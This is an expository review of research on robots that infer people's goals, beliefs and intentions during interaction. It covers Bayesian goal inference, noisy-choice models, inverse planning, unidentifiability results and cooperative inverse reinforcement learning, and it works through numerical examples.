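# Modelling a Person's Beliefs and Intentions to Align Robots During Interaction

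## The problem of learning what a person wants during a task

In research on robots that work with people, value alignment means that a robot's goals agree with those of the person it serves. One way to achieve this is to give the robot a model of the person's beliefs, wants and intentions, so that the robot can work out the person's goals from a few actions or answers during the task.

A robot searching a dangerous area for a safe route may find suspicious devices and unexplored ground near its path, but every detour takes time. A commander who has to reach casualties wants the shortest route, while one who has to clear the way for a convoy wants each device checked. The robot can see the terrain, but only the commander knows the purpose of the mission. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer game based on this situation, in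 which a human commander guides simulated scouts. The mission gives a percentage to each of four goals: saving time, exploring, investigating bombs and collecting resources. These percentages are goal weights, or numbers for how much each goal matters to the person.

### Why not set the goals beforehand

An engineer could write the weights into the robot before it leaves. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, this means writing a reward function, the rule that assigns the score. This is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers had set rewards for self-driving cars. Eight research teams described their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably. A commander usually gets only one attempt, which is too few for this method.

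Weights that pass such testing can still fail later. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers check a reward against the situations they think of, and that the same reward can be misleading on a new type of terrain. The engineer is also often not the person whose wishes count. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied this case by asking practitioners to choose reward functions that fit someone else's preferences. Newer tools take over only part of the work. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms of the reward step by step from a description of the task, but it still relies on preference queries, in which someone chooses between options, to narrow down the weights.

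The other obvious approach is to learn the weights from data. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert at work to infer a reward function that would explain what the expert did. Other methods learn from ratings, typically by showing people two clips of behaviour and asking which is better. Both approaches make sense when the goals will stay the same for a long time, but they fit the commander's case badly. Recordings of earlier commanders show what those commanders wanted, and for a new kind of mission there may be no recordings at all. If the commander hears halfway through the search that someone is trapped in one of the buildings, the weights that suited the first half are wrong for the second, and there is no time to gather new data. Yuan and colleagues add that in military and medical work such data can be expensive or impossible to get.

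The amount of data these methods need varies enormously, and not all of them need a lot. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) cites a method that learned complex tasks from about an hour of a person's comparisons. An hour is little time to spend teaching a skill that a robot will use for years, but it is a lot to ask of the commander in Yuan and colleagues' game, where a whole session lasted between 21 and 32 minutes on average, depending on how much the scouts explained. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert compared 148 pairs of clips to state preferences about landing a spacecraft in a simple simulation.

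ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict the behaviour of simulated agents, is an extreme case. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats an estimate that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to see about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to get through that many in six months. However, ToMnet used these samples to learn how agents behave in general and could then adjust to a particular agent from a few observations, so it would not need another 32 million for each new user.

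Large language models have not solved this problem. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that robots that use them can now carry out many tasks once thought out of reach, but argue that finishing a task is not enough if the robot ignores how the person would like it done.

A model of the person is supposed to reduce the data a robot needs by supplying assumptions. If the robot assumes that commanders mostly approve detours that serve their goals, each approval makes some possible weights more likely and others less likely, so the robot may learn a lot from a dozen approvals. But making such assumptions may first require a good deal of data from other people. For one of their experiments, Bhat and Shi worked out a typical person's weights from data that earlier participants had supplied.

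### Beliefs, wants and theory of mind

A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. A want, which psychologists usually call a "desire", is an outcome the person would like to bring about. An intention is the course of action the person has settled on to get what they want, given what they believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Even if her phone is on the kitchen table, the search makes sense because she believes the phone is in her purse.

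Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. In its classic test, from 1983, the psychologists Wimmer and Perner told children aged three to nine a story in which a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while he is away. The children had to show where he would look for it when he returned. According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds, 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the oldest group answered correctly in both of two such stories. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the middle group's wrong answers came with a failure to remember where the object had first been.

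Wimmer and Perner then also gave the character an intention, either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Of the children who had understood his mistaken belief, 85 per cent also understood that he would direct the friend to the old, empty place and, in trying to deceive the rival, would send him to the object. Roboticists often use a later variant, the Sally–Anne test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box.

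The belief in these stories has to be false because predictions based on a person's beliefs differ from predictions based on the facts only when those beliefs are wrong. As Bloom and German (2000) explain, someone who knows there is chocolate in the basket can predict that a hungry person will look there without thinking about that person's mind. The difference matters for robots too. Suppose the commander's map is out of date, and the commander orders the robot along a path that runs through a minefield. A robot that reasons only from the real terrain will conclude that the commander cares little about safety, whereas one that allows for the old map will leave its estimate of the weights unchanged and report the mines.

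The idea of giving robots a theory of mind entered humanoid robotics around the turn of the century. By 2002 roboticists had taken Leslie's and Baron-Cohen's psychological accounts of how children acquire this ability as possible designs for a robot, and hoped that building them would also help to compare the two theories. Their working systems could only find faces and eyes and tell animate things from inanimate ones. Interest has since grown, partly because robots in everyday settings have to adapt to each user's personality, preferences and needs, as *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) notes. Some researchers doubt that a robot needs a theory of mind to work well with people.

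### Tools that most of the methods share

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its commander, "thorough" and "hurried", and starts by giving each a probability of 50 per cent. These starting probabilities are its prior. Suppose also that a thorough commander would approve a detour to inspect a device 73 per cent of the time, and a hurried one 27 per cent. The robot proposes such a detour, and the commander approves. The robot multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of an approval under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability of "thorough" is now 73 per cent, and a second approval of a similar detour would raise it to 88 per cent. Real systems usually consider a range of weights instead of two types of commander, but the arithmetic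 is the same.

To use this rule the robot needs to know how likely each kind of person is to take each action. The most common answer is the noisy-choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β × its worth):

P(*a*) = exp(β × worth(*a*)) / sum of exp(β × worth) over all available actions

An action's worth is typically the sum of each goal's outcome multiplied by that goal's weight. The rationality coefficient β states how reliably the person picks the better option. If a thorough commander values the detour one unit more than walking on, and a hurried one values it one unit less, then β = 1 gives the 73 and 27 per cent above. With β = 0 both commanders choose at random, so the robot learns nothing from an approval. With β = 3 the thorough commander approves 95 per cent of the time, so a single approval makes the robot almost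 certain that the commander is thorough, even if the commander pressed the wrong button. Only the product of β and worth enters the formula, so the robot can't tell a person who chooses carelessly between options that differ a lot in worth from one who chooses carefully between options that hardly differ.

Researchers can also build trust into the rule. Bhat and Shi's simulated robot makes recommendations, and their model assumes that a person accepts a recommendation out of trust with a probability equal to their level of trust, and otherwise makes a noisy choice. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of what the person wants. At a trust level of 0.8 (and β = 1), a commander's acceptance of a recommended detour would raise the probability of "thorough" from 50 per cent to only about 53, because either kind of commander would probably have accepted it. A refusal would still move the robot's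 estimate as far as it would in a model without trust. How much the robot learns from the same click thus depends on its human model, the assumptions it makes about how beliefs and wants turn into behaviour.

The remaining tool, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is for planning when part of the situation is hidden. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and what the planner can observe along the way. Since the planner cannot see the true state, it keeps a probability for each possible state and chooses actions on that basis. A good plan can include actions whose only use is to find something out. Suppose a scout at a fork thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the short path is blocked, which would add ten steps. The long path always adds four. Taking the short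 path without checking adds three steps on average. If the scout can look round the corner in one step, looking first adds only 2.2 on average, because the scout takes that one step and then has a 30 per cent chance of needing the long path.

The hidden part can be the terrain, as in that example, or the commander's goal weights. Asking the commander a question gives information about the weights, just as looking round the corner gives information about the terrain. Researchers also apply the model to the person, treating them as the planner with a partial view. Solving a POMDP exactly is rarely practical, so some systems approximate. For example, Yuan and colleagues' scouts sample possible states of the map and compare only a selection of plans.

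### What counts as success

In most of these experiments, a person's "values" are the relative importance of a few task goals, such as time and safety, not moral convictions. Other research uses the word in a social or ethical sense. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, surveyed 172 papers and found that authors often use "value alignment" imprecisely. Their first screening excluded papers that did not use "values" in a social or ethical sense. The distinction matters because a robot could learn a commander's goal weights perfectly and still help to carry out an atrocity.

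Even in the narrow sense, papers on the subject tend to conflate three claims: that the robot infers the person's goals correctly, that the person understands what the robot is pursuing, and that the team does better as a result. Each needs its own measurement. To check the robot's inference, an experimenter compares its estimated weights with the true ones. This is easiest when the experimenter has assigned the weights, as Yuan and colleagues did. When people bring their own priorities, as in Bhat and Shi's study, their self-reports are the closest available substitute for the true weights. To check the person's understanding, the experimenter has to ask the person what the robot is trying to do. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that there was then no comprehensive way to assess this. To measure team performance, the experimenter needs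 a score for the task itself.

Yuan and colleagues found that longer explanations from the scouts gave people a better idea of the scouts' current weights than brief explanations did, but didn't make the scouts' own inferences significantly more accurate. They left the effect on task performance to later work.

Bhat and Shi measured performance with 54 students, who searched a simulated town with a drone. At each of 40 sites, the drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but meeting a gunman without it reduced health. Each participant worked with three versions of the recommendation system. One kept fixed weights for health and time, one learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's behaviour, and one learned the weights and also used them to choose its recommendations.

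In the experiment without a good prior, with 24 participants, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.42 for the fixed version, which learned nothing, and 0.65 for the version that adopted the person's weights. People also followed the adopting version's advice at more sites, about 36 compared with 28 for the fixed version. The version that learned the weights but did not adopt them scored 0.45 on trust, hardly better than the fixed version. Team performance, which Bhat and Shi scored using each person's stated priorities, rose from 45.9 with the fixed version to 51.6 with the adopting version, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people and such widely varying scores, the experiment does not establish a benefit to performance, but it could easily have missed a real one of that size.

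In the other experiment, with 30 participants, the system started from the typical weights of earlier participants, and nearly all the differences disappeared. The only significant one favoured the fixed version, which people were more inclined to rely on than the version that adapted to them. Bhat and Shi suggest that the typical weights already suited most of these students, who as a group cared more about health than time, and that the small adjustments may have made the system seem less predictable. If they are right, learning a person's goals during the task helps mainly when people differ in ways nobody could have predicted.

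## Inferring wants and beliefs from actions

Inverse planning means working back from a person's actions to the wants and beliefs that would have made those actions sensible. Ordinary planning works out actions from wants and beliefs. To invert this, a robot plans from many possible combinations of wants and beliefs and checks which ones lead to what the person did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other, and *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), by the same researchers, extended it to infer beliefs and wants together. The robot's estimate of what the person wants and believes is its first-order model of that person.

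### The calculation step by step

In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben picks a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the tin contains tuna. Suppose a shopping robot is watching him. Based on earlier trips, it estimates a probability of 0.95 that Ben prefers tuna. Because the tins look alike, it also estimates a probability of 0.1 that he has mistaken this one for tuna, whatever he prefers.

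The robot first lists every pair of want and belief, with its prior probability. For each pair, it plans forward to predict what Ben would do if he had that want and belief. It then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed action given that pair. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that Ben always takes the tin he thinks is the one he wants.

| Ben wants | Ben thinks the anchovy tin holds | Prior | Would he take it? | Product |
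|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | Tuna | 0.095 | Yes | 0.095 |
| Tuna | Anchovies | 0.855 | No | 0 |
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 0.045 | Yes | 0.045 |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 0.005 | No | 0 |

The products add up to 0.14. The robot divides by that total and gets a chance of 0.095/0.14, or about 68 per cent, that Ben took the tin by mistake, and about 32 per cent that he wanted anchovies.

A robot that ignores beliefs cannot account for a mistake, so it concludes that Ben certainly likes anchovies and may bring him more. Allowing for random slips only partly corrects this. If the robot assumes that Ben grabs the wrong tin once in a hundred times, it is still 84 per cent sure that he likes anchovies. If he takes a second tin before opening the first, it becomes 99.8 per cent sure, because two independent slips are very unlikely. But a false belief produces the same error every time, so the robot that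 allows for one stays 68 per cent sure.

The general rule is the Bayesian updating used for the commander's goal weights, with beliefs added:

P(wants, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | wants, beliefs) × P(wants, beliefs)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and represents the final rescaling. The term P(action | wants, beliefs) usually comes from the noisy-choice rule, except that the robot calculates each action's worth from what the person believes rather than from what is true. For a series of actions, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the robot multiplies in one such term for each action and revises the person's supposed beliefs after each step, because people see new things as they act.

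### Experiments with onlookers

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this calculation matches what people conclude when they watch someone. In the animations, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might be parked. He can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

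The model infers the student's wants and beliefs by the same steps as with Ben's tin, but it also calculates what he can see from each position and how that changes his beliefs. Walking takes a little effort, so passing a truck is evidence that he hoped for something better. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the character liked each truck and what he first believed was in the hidden spot. In the second, 176 people knew only a character's path and order of preference, and had to work out where three food carts stood. This kind of inference is useful to a robot too, since a person's movements can reveal things the robot cannot see.

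The researchers compared the full model with two cut-down versions and with a rule based only on cues such as movement towards a truck. The correlations below show how closely each matched the onlookers' average judgements, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

| Model | Wants | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the character knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
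| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes true beliefs unsurprisingly fails to predict judgements about beliefs, but it also does worse on wants, much as the robot that ignored beliefs misjudged Ben. The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, though Baker and colleagues had to fit separate weights for each experiment, ten for the first and 48 for the second. The 0.91 for wants is a little less impressive than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within a type, the model's finer predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings.

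These results measure agreement with onlookers. They cannot tell us how often the method would identify a real person's wants, because the student in the animation is a triangle that has none. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they are, and a robot that copied human onlookers would make the same mistake. The experiments also show the student walking alone, without anyone to interact with. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the model that best matched people's judgements added penalties that depend on the relationship between the two people involved. Someone may avoid asking a new boss for a favour that they would happily ask of a friend, and a robot that counts only physical effort would misread the reluctance.

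### People who give in to temptation or plan badly

Temptation, like a false belief, can make actions misrepresent wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added temptation to the model through hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Preferences can therefore reverse as a choice comes closer. In the paper's simplest version, a person divides a reward by one plus the delay in days. They would then choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. A month in advance, though, they would choose $110 after 31 days (which feels like $3.44) over $100 after 30 days ($3.23).

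In one example, a character named Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, which suggests that she did not set out for doughnuts. The model can explain her path as that of someone who preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation. Another character, Beth, foresees it and takes a longer route to the café.

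A group of 120 people rated explanations of these paths, knowing that the characters were well informed and had chosen the café before. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. Another 71 people, who didn't have that background, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation as people did. A short path can therefore fit several quite different explanations, and a robot has to consider them all until it sees more.

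In their last experiment, a character went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by Beth's long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. This result, which Evans and colleagues treat as support for the model, is weak evidence. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly divided, and the share of people who hold a view is not the same as one observer's confidence in it. The experiment does show that many people do not simply assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

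People also fail to get what they want because they do not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which a character wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A short-sighted character may use a key on the first door in front of a gem and then have none left for the next door. An observer who expects good planning will take this as a sign that the character wanted something else.

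Their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, models people as looking ahead a limited distance, carrying out a partial plan, and then planning again. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the character moves, the program extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the move, and gradually discards the rest. It therefore does not have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal beforehand. Preparation took about three seconds in the gem maze, compared with 55 minutes for a standard Bayesian method.

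Halfway through the characters' actions, the program ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of gem mazes with three possible goals, 84 per cent of block-spelling tasks with five possible words, and 87 per cent of simulated computer break-ins with 20 possible goals. The standard method did no better than guessing in the mazes and the break-ins, mainly because it could not finish its calculations. It reached 60, 80 and 100 per cent when the researchers gave it the paths in advance to focus its calculations on the relevant situations, so the new program's clear advantage is that it can work during the task.

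Most of those characters were simulated, and the program that generated the imperfect ones planned in the same way the method assumes. A small test with five real people is therefore more informative. After seeing three-quarters of their actions, the method identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time and the right word 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging because the model had not been fitted to these people, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time with only a few goals to choose from.

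*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips of the hand and temporary confusion about the goal, such as stacking "paer" when one means "pear". In the maze, the model's guesses correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 human onlookers. In one scene, a character who wants the red gem uses up a key and locks itself out. At that moment, people become more confident that it wants the red gem, and the new model also assigns that goal a higher probability. A noisy-choice model instead shifts probability from the red gem to the yellow one, the only gem still within reach without a key. A robot using the noisy-choice model would offer help with the wrong goal just when the person needed help.

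### Why a few actions can be enough

The observers in these experiments need at most a few dozen moves because the researchers give them the map, the list of possible goals, the priors, and a planner that predicts what a person with each goal would do. If there are 20 equally likely goals and each action rules out half of those remaining, four or five actions can identify the right one. A list of a thousand goals would take only about ten. But the observers cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list, however many actions they see.

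Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people plan imperfectly but then mostly do what they planned, so picking up a key that is useless for getting the red gem is strong evidence that the person doesn't want that gem. If the robot assumed that any single step might be random, it would have to see more steps before drawing that conclusion.

Other studies reduce the data needed by assuming different things are known. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) modelled users who forget what they have seen and then act sensibly on a faulty memory. Its program estimated how forgetful a user was from fewer than 100 steps in a small maze, while also tracking what the user currently believed. But the users were simulated, and the program was given the maze and the form of memory decay, so it only had to estimate the rate. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025)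 recovered what simulated drivers tended to overlook, but took their goals as given. A household robot would have to estimate a person's goals, beliefs and weaknesses together, which takes more evidence than estimating one of them.

It also takes more computing. In real settings the possible mental states may be endless, and planning forward from each takes a lot of computation (*MindZero*, 2026). *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) is one of several recent attempts to have software build part of the model. It replaces the fixed list of goals with short computer programs that describe what the person is trying to do.

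### Why many wants fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data, behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that infinitely many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour in any single task. Some of the differences do not matter to a robot serving Ben. If his liking for every tin went up by the same amount, or doubled, he would make the same choices everywhere. Other differences matter and are easy to miss. If the shop sells only tuna and anchovies, Ben's choices there cannot show how he feels about sardines.

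Observing a person in more varied situations can fill gaps of that kind, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed for people who choose optimally. A robot could therefore look for revealing situations instead of waiting for them. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies this idea by choosing the environments in which the observer will learn most from behaviour. The robot would learn more by turning the label towards Ben than by watching him take ten more tins.

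All this assumes that the robot knows how Ben's wants lead to his actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this link a "planner" and prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Ben may like anchovies and choose what he likes most, hate them and reliably choose what he hates most, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation can predict every purchase he will ever make, so the robot can't tell which is right by watching him in more shops.

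Armstrong and Mindermann show that the robot cannot rule out the contrived account on which Ben loves what he hates by preferring simpler explanations, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. They also argue that the account with no wants is shorter than a realistic one, because a realistic account has to describe all of Ben's actual biases. They do not prove this, but it is hard to see how a detailed description of human irrationality could be shorter than a description of the behaviour with no wants in it.

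The robot therefore needs normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it cannot get these from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions and largely share them, or the onlookers in the food-truck experiments could not have agreed so well with a single model. I think inverse planning is best understood as the robot borrowing some of the assumptions that people use to interpret each other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the choice rules that researchers commonly use. If the rule is wrong, more data can make the robot confident in the wrong answer. A person who knows that the robot is watching may also choose actions to teach it, which calls for a different rule.

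### Inferring wants from other wants

A robot will never observe a person acting on most of their wants. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had a chance to show it by running away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. Recommendation services such as Spotify can predict some unseen preferences from the choices of similar people, but this method works badly for wants that depend on someone's personal circumstances, and it cannot work for events without precedent.

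His alternative is to use the relation between means and ends. Just as people act to get what they want, they want some things because those things lead to others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, a robot can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, even if it has never seen her near a clinic. It can also reason the other way, from her getting the vaccine to her wanting to avoid flu. His formula for how much a person values an outcome *o* is:

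V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

Here r(*o*) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the things it affects. The impact on each is the difference the person expects *o* to make, which simplifies to:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* | *o*) − P(*x* | not *o*)]

Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. The impact is −100 × (0.08 − 0.20), or 12. If she rates the needle at −3, being vaccinated is worth 9 to her. The probabilities must describe what she thinks the vaccine causes, not just what she thinks is correlated with it. With longer causal chains, the robot must also avoid counting the same outcome twice. It can count missing work as part of how bad flu is or as a separate effect of the vaccine, but not as both.

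This would help with the commander and the scouts. A commander probably doesn't want devices inspected for the sake of it. A robot that knew the purpose was to get a convoy through safely could infer that inspections matter less once the convoy has turned back, without waiting for the commander to approve or refuse more detours. Most of the methods above cannot do this, because they give each goal a number without recording why the person wants it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this gap among the limits of their program.

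But the formula needs the person's causal beliefs and basic wants as inputs. If Miriam thinks the vaccine does nothing, being vaccinated is worth −3 to her, and she will refuse it however much she dreads flu. A robot that assumed she shared its medical knowledge would predict that she accepts. Inferring her wants from her actions also remains ambiguous, since she may have had the vaccine to protect her grandmother or to satisfy an employer. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to avoid being stung and knows that scorpions sting, but the robot would still be wrong about someone who keeps them as pets. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a proposal but no experiment. The proposal seems most promising for wants that follow from needs almost everyone shares, and less so for trade-offs on which people differ, where the robot would still have to watch or ask.

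### Wants that rest on false beliefs

If a robot can tell that a want depends on a false belief, it has to decide whether to act on that want or on what the person would want if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of whether a robot should help someone get cigarettes when they want to smoke only because they wrongly think it does little harm to their health.

The case for serving the better-informed want is that the mistaken one is only a means to an end. Ben wanted the tin only because he thought it held tuna, so a robot that helps him carry home anchovies serves none of his purposes. In the formula, the robot can keep everything Ben or the smoker cares about and correct only the probabilities, so it does not impose its own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hope that machines will help with the goals people most value rather than those they seem to be acting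 towards.

However, the person can speak up for what they want now, while the robot has to guess what they would want if they were better informed. In Ben's case that guess had a 32 per cent chance of being wrong. Smoking is a harder case, because plenty of people smoke knowing the risks, and the robot would need to know how much the person enjoys it and how they weigh pleasure now against illness later. A robot allowed to overrule any want it traces to an error could overrule many of the person's wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that this kind of assistance can reduce people's autonomy, and ask that it depend on their willing consent.

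Under a practical rule in *MindHelper* (2026), a household robot says nothing about a person's false belief until the belief stops the person from completing a task. When David cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. The rule avoids constant correction, and it works here because David's goal is not in doubt. But the smoker can buy and light a cigarette without difficulty, so the same rule would have the robot keep quiet about the one fact that would change the smoker's mind.

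When there is time, it seems better for the robot to tell the person what it knows than to fetch the cigarettes or refuse without explaining. If the robot tells Ben that the tin holds anchovies, he can put it back or keep it, and either way the robot learns what he wants. It is harder when the person does not believe the robot or when there is no time to explain. If a commander with an outdated map is about to step into a minefield, I think the robot should block the way first and explain afterwards, since a few seconds' delay does the commander little harm if the robot is wrong.

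## Interpreting actions that are meant to teach

People act differently when they know someone is learning from them. A cook washes their hands after handling raw chicken, but in front of a beginner they may do it slowly and make sure the beginner sees. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, with online participants who moved around a grid.

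In the first experiment, people had to reach one of three goals. One group only had to get there, while the other had to show a partner which goal held the reward. Although arriving was enough to identify the goal, the second group more often took a route that ruled out the other two goals before they arrived. They did so in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

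The second experiment, with 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. The participants knew which colours were safe and which lost them two points when stepped on. Those who were just doing the task took short routes to the goal. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route crossed several safe colours on the way and sometimes looped between them. The loops earned no points, but they made it clear that those colours were safe.

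A robot that expects everyone to be efficient will struggle to explain the loops. It will also fail to learn from what a teacher leaves out. If someone trying to show every safe colour never steps on purple, purple is probably dangerous, whereas someone in a hurry may just not have passed it.

A literal human acts only to achieve the goal, not to inform the robot, and a literal robot assumes that people act this way. The programs that watched the food-truck and gem-maze characters were literal in this sense. A pedagogic human chooses actions partly to teach the robot. A pragmatic robot expects this and draws inferences from what the person did not do.

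### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described teaching and learning of this kind as a two-player game. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
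- Θ, the possible objectives, one of which (θ) is the person's true objective
- *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- *P*₀, the starting probabilities of states and objectives, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

When the game starts, the person learns θ and the robot does not. From then on both players see the state and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize expected total reward. The robot aims to satisfy the person's wants without adopting them as its own. If the person wants coffee, the robot aims for the person to have it.

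The person has a reason to keep the robot well informed, even without an added reward for teaching, because the robot's mistakes hurt them both equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that takes the person's actions literally would see two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's.

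An expert who demonstrates a task as efficiently as possible may therefore be a poor teacher, even for a robot that expects efficiency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of goal weights. The robot always used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and it did better when the demonstrator chose informative routes instead of the most rewarding ones.

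The definition allows many solutions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that one efficient solution is for the person to transmit θ by an agreed strategy, after which both players do the task. The hard part in practice is finding a strategy that real people will use to communicate the goal.

### Stopping the regress of beliefs about beliefs

The robot needs a belief about the person's objective in order to help. The person can teach well only if they know what the robot believes, and the robot can interpret that teaching only if it knows what the person thinks it believes, and so on without end.

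Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the regress by solving for both players' policies together as a single POMDP. This works if both players are perfectly rational and can agree on a plan beforehand, but a robot's designers can't program the person to follow one. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) borrowed an alternative from research on how people teach each other. They looked for a fixed point, meaning a way of acting and a way of interpreting actions that already take each other into account, so that further reasoning about what the other player thinks changes neither.

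In their version the person sees the robot's action before choosing. The person follows the noisy-choice rule, with rationality coefficient β:

P(*a*ₕ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᵣ; θ) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ))

Here *b* is the robot's current belief, which assigns a probability to each possible objective. *Q* is the total reward the team can expect from these actions if θ is the true objective. Because *Q* depends on *b*, an action can be worth taking just because it corrects the robot's belief, which makes the person pedagogic.

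The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the person's choice rule as the likelihood:

*b*′(θ) ∝ P(*a*ₕ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᵣ; θ) × *b*(θ)

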